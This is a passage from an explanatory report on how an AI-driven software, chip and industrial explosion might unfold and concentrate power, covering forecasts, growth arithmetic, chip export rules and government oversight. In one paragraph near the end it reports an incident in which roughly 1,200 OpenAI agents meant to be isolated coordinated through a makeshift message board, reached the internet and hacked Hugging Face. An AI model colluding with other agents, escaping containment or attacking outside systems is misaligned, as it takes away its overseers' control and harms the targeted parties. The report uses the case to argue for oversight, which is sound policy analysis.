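| Lifland and Kokotajlo, at 65% of that pace | Coding in late 2027 | About a year and a half |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Coding in November 2027, January 2029 or January 2030 (three medians) | |
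| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably 2027 | 35 to 65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Slightly under 50% in 2027, likely by the end of 2028 | Soon afterwards, no figure |
| OpenAI | March 2028 (a goal) | |
| Forecasting Research Institute | | AI ahead of top professionals in all mainly non-physical work in 2047 to 2050 |

The early and late dates are partly compatible. AI could take over research at AI companies in 2028 and still need years to outdo good lawyers, teachers and managers at every part of their jobs. But someone who expects a rapid software explosion can't also expect AI to need two decades to outdo those professionals, so forecasters disagree mostly about how long the software stage lasts and how far its results spread.

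Older models don't clearly separate the stages. In his 2023 takeoff model, Tom Davidson estimated the time from AI that could do 20% of all thinking work to AI that could do all of it. The median was about three years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. This estimate covered AI research and everything else together, while Forethought's later work separates them into stages.

None of the forecasts in the table gives a date for AI taking over chip research or chip production, but construction and ramp-up times give a rough idea of when new factories could add to supply. If AI took over AI research in late 2027 and chipmakers immediately broke ground on additional factories, at TSMC's present speed the buildings would be ready in late 2029 or 2030, and the factories would reach full output between late 2030 and late 2032. Any large increase in chip supply before then would have to come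 from factories already planned or from getting more out of existing ones.

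## Who would control each stage?

A software explosion can run on chips that one company already has, whereas a full-stack explosion also needs mines, builders and power plants in many countries. Forethought therefore expects power to be most concentrated if software drives progress and most widely spread if industry does. This is a reasonable starting point, but the winner of the software stage might use its lead to dominate the later ones. Power could also spread across more countries while being held by fewer people within each.

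### Who has what each stage needs?

The leader in a software explosion needs little help from anyone else. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers on its existing chips, give or take a factor of ten, if AI researchers as good as human experts cost no more to run than today's models. The leading companies employ only thousands of people. The estimate assumes that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 on a research task of up to eight hours.

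Most AI chips are in the United States, and most of the leading developers are American, so Forethought expects a software explosion to begin there. If the leader got far enough ahead, power could end up with one country or even one company. However, many AI companies rent their chips, so the owner of the best algorithms may still depend on a cloud provider.

An AI-technology explosion would give leverage to chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Forethought calls their power indirect, because they would supply the chips without controlling the AI. But a sole supplier can still be very powerful. If ASML stopped delivering lithography machines, no chipmaker could replace them for years. This stage would spread power to only a few more countries and perhaps a dozen companies.

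The current dispute over the MATCH Act shows that this leverage works in both directions. The bill, which is before the US Congress, would extend American export controls to European makers of chipmaking equipment. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reports that it targets China's immersion lithography systems, an older type than ASML's most advanced machines, and gives allies 150 days to align their own controls. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill. Germany has a stake because two of ASML's key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. The United States can't treat its allies' suppliers as its own, but the bill's sponsors evidently think it can pressure them.

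Forethought thinks a full-stack explosion is more likely to involve countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, which could expand industry quickly, and that authoritarian countries may have an advantage. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such countries could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the industrial one. Chip factory construction times give little support to the idea of an authoritarian advantage, since Japan, a democracy, had the shortest average in CSET's figures. China also lacks access to ASML's most advanced machines, so it might expand its production of steel, power and robot bodies much faster than its supply of chips to control the robots.

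### More countries, but fewer people?

Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Binder argues that this need has helped to keep governments accountable. A fully automated economy would remove that need. Binder compares the result to a petrostate, whose rulers can ignore their people because the money comes from oil. The number of powerful countries could then grow while most people in each lost influence.

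Automation could also remove a check on leaders from within the state. Tom Davidson points out in an interview with Gultasli for the European Center for Populism Studies that soldiers can refuse illegal orders and officials can delay carrying them out. Developers could build AI systems that always obey, and a leader with enough of them would need far fewer people willing to cooperate.

The petrostate comparison doesn't imply that this outcome is inevitable. Norway has remained a democracy with a large oil income, but it was one before it found oil. Chan and colleagues similarly want safeguards on government use of AI in place before the most capable systems arrive, because legal and institutional ones can take years to establish.

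### What is a head start worth?

Binder calculates that if an automated economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. The advantage depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time of industry | Advantage from a six-month lead | Advantage from a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 times | 256 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 20 months (Binder's estimate if half of output is reinvested) | 1.2 times | 2.3 times |
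| 3 years | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |

Once the follower starts, both economies double at the same pace and the ratio stops growing. The calculation also assumes that they begin with equal amounts of industry. China manufactures more than the United States, so the United States would first have to use any lead to make up the difference. A lead would also matter less in the early years, because electricity generation would expand slowly at first.

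A lead of a few months in software would produce a decisive industrial lead only if industry doubled in size very quickly or the leader kept its AI from everyone else. Rivals could catch up if the leader reached a point where it could not improve its software any further.

A software lead could matter sooner in military affairs, where no factory would have to double its output first. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack the leader before its lead became decisive.

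### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A steady growth rate preserves a lead, but an accelerating one can enlarge it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay by Davidson, illustrates this with hyperbolic growth:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is a country's initial output and t is time. The growth rate is k times current output, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose one group of countries starts with 60% of world output and a second group has the rest. By the time the larger group has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger group's share is 86%. When the larger group has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%.

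This equation has the same unrealistic end date as the simple software models. If construction time limits how fast an economy can double, the larger economy reaches that limit first. The smaller one eventually grows just as fast, and their shares then stop changing. The leader would still be further ahead than it was at the start, though not necessarily dominant.

Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. It would need more than half to outgrow them. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of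 world output.

No country makes everything it needs, either. Forethought imagines that cutting off trade reduces output everywhere to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubles every year would need about 19 months to recover, and its government might accept that delay to gain dominance. But some countries might suffer more than others. A country without lithography machines could spend many years learning to make them while its rivals continued to grow.

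Forethought considers copying a more serious objection than either of these. The leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own models on a better model's output. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would have good reason to sell their services abroad. For example, AI might direct workers in German factories to build better robots, so the next generation of robots would start out in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

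American companies might collect most of the profits and gradually buy the factories, which would concentrate control even though production stayed widely spread. Forethought raises this possibility without settling it.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, thinks copying would become much harder after a software explosion. Spies would have nobody to recruit because no human would know the important secrets, and it would be easy to keep the AIs from leaking them. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world with a lead of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo.

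The last step is doubtful. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Developers can't yet assume they control what their AI shares. Secrecy would also do little to protect a robot that customers can easily take apart.

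Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. It thinks the most likely version is a US-led group that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. But the members would have to trust one another, because 51 of 100 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, and 26 of those 51 could then outgrow the remaining 25.

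A country might achieve military dominance without outgrowing everyone else. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, which would be enough. The 30-year figure is presumably based on how long countries have recently taken to double their output. In Binder's calculation, however, industry doubles without any new technology, so a country with twice its rival's output would have twice as many weapons of the same quality.

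Forethought considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. In its example, a company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and doubles it every month for nine months, reaching $512 trillion, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. At one doubling a year, the company would need more than eight years to overtake the rest of the world, and its rivals would be growing too. Forethought later judged monthly doubling more plausible if the company had already been through a software explosion. The company's government would also have to let it acquire enormous industrial and potentially military power.

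### What could governments see and control?

The main thing governments lack in the software stage is information. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what to measure. They propose standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. The spending data would also help researchers estimate the returns to research.

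They also suggest placing independent inspectors inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Data centre operators could prepare ways to pause particular research workloads, and governments could limit how much capabilities may rise within a given period. Such powers are open to abuse, and Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

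So far, American AI companies have mostly made voluntary commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six of them signed a White House accord on 29 September. They have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). This could give outsiders better access, but auditors checking model safety won't necessarily measure whether research is accelerating. The redactions in METR's study of Anthropic show how much a company can still withhold from the public.

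Governments have firmer control over chips. The United States already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent computing power in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this gap. It took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

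- Exporters need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which equals about 760 of NVIDIA's H100 chips.
- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips among several sites.
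- Data centres that already provide this much computing power have 90 days to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence as well, except for some sales to American companies.

Restrictions on renting computing power can take effect quickly, because a data centre can cut off a customer without moving any hardware. But they can't take away chips that a company already owns. They also don't slow a software explosion at an American company, and might even increase that company's lead by holding back foreign competitors.

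In the production stage, governments can also withhold permits for factories, power plants and grid connections. Binder objects that a ban would just move the factories elsewhere, perhaps to China. This objection is strong for ordinary factories but weaker for advanced chips, because a chipmaker that moves to another country still needs ASML's machines. A few governments acting together could therefore restrict advanced chip production almost anywhere.

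### How much warning would there be?

The delays in each loop give a rough idea of how long governments would have to respond:

| Stage | What outsiders might notice | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Faster model releases, unless the company keeps its best models to itself | Weeks or months, possibly none |
| Chip technology | New chip designs and large orders for them | Several months to a year |
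| Chip production | Construction sites, permit applications and equipment orders | Three to five years for new factories at full output |

Davidson considers the software loop the most politically destabilising because it could be fast and secret. A company might use its best AI for research instead of selling it, and outsiders would see no new products or buildings. Data centres, by contrast, are visible enough that local communities already campaign against them.

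Faster progress also makes every delay more harmful. Davidson thinks technology might eventually advance, and political crises unfold, ten times as fast as in the past. In the two years it took to pass a law, the world would then go through the equivalent of twenty years of change. Davidson suggests that AI could help governments negotiate and decide more quickly, while Chan and colleagues recommend writing emergency plans and running war games in advance.

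The longer warning in the production stage could be misleading. A chip factory looks much the same from outside whether it is part of an ordinary investment boom or the start of an explosion. If a software explosion also produced AI that could shorten construction, governments would have less than three to five years of warning. TSMC is already expanding quickly, so some of the factories a full-stack explosion would use may be finished before anyone knows the explosion has begun.
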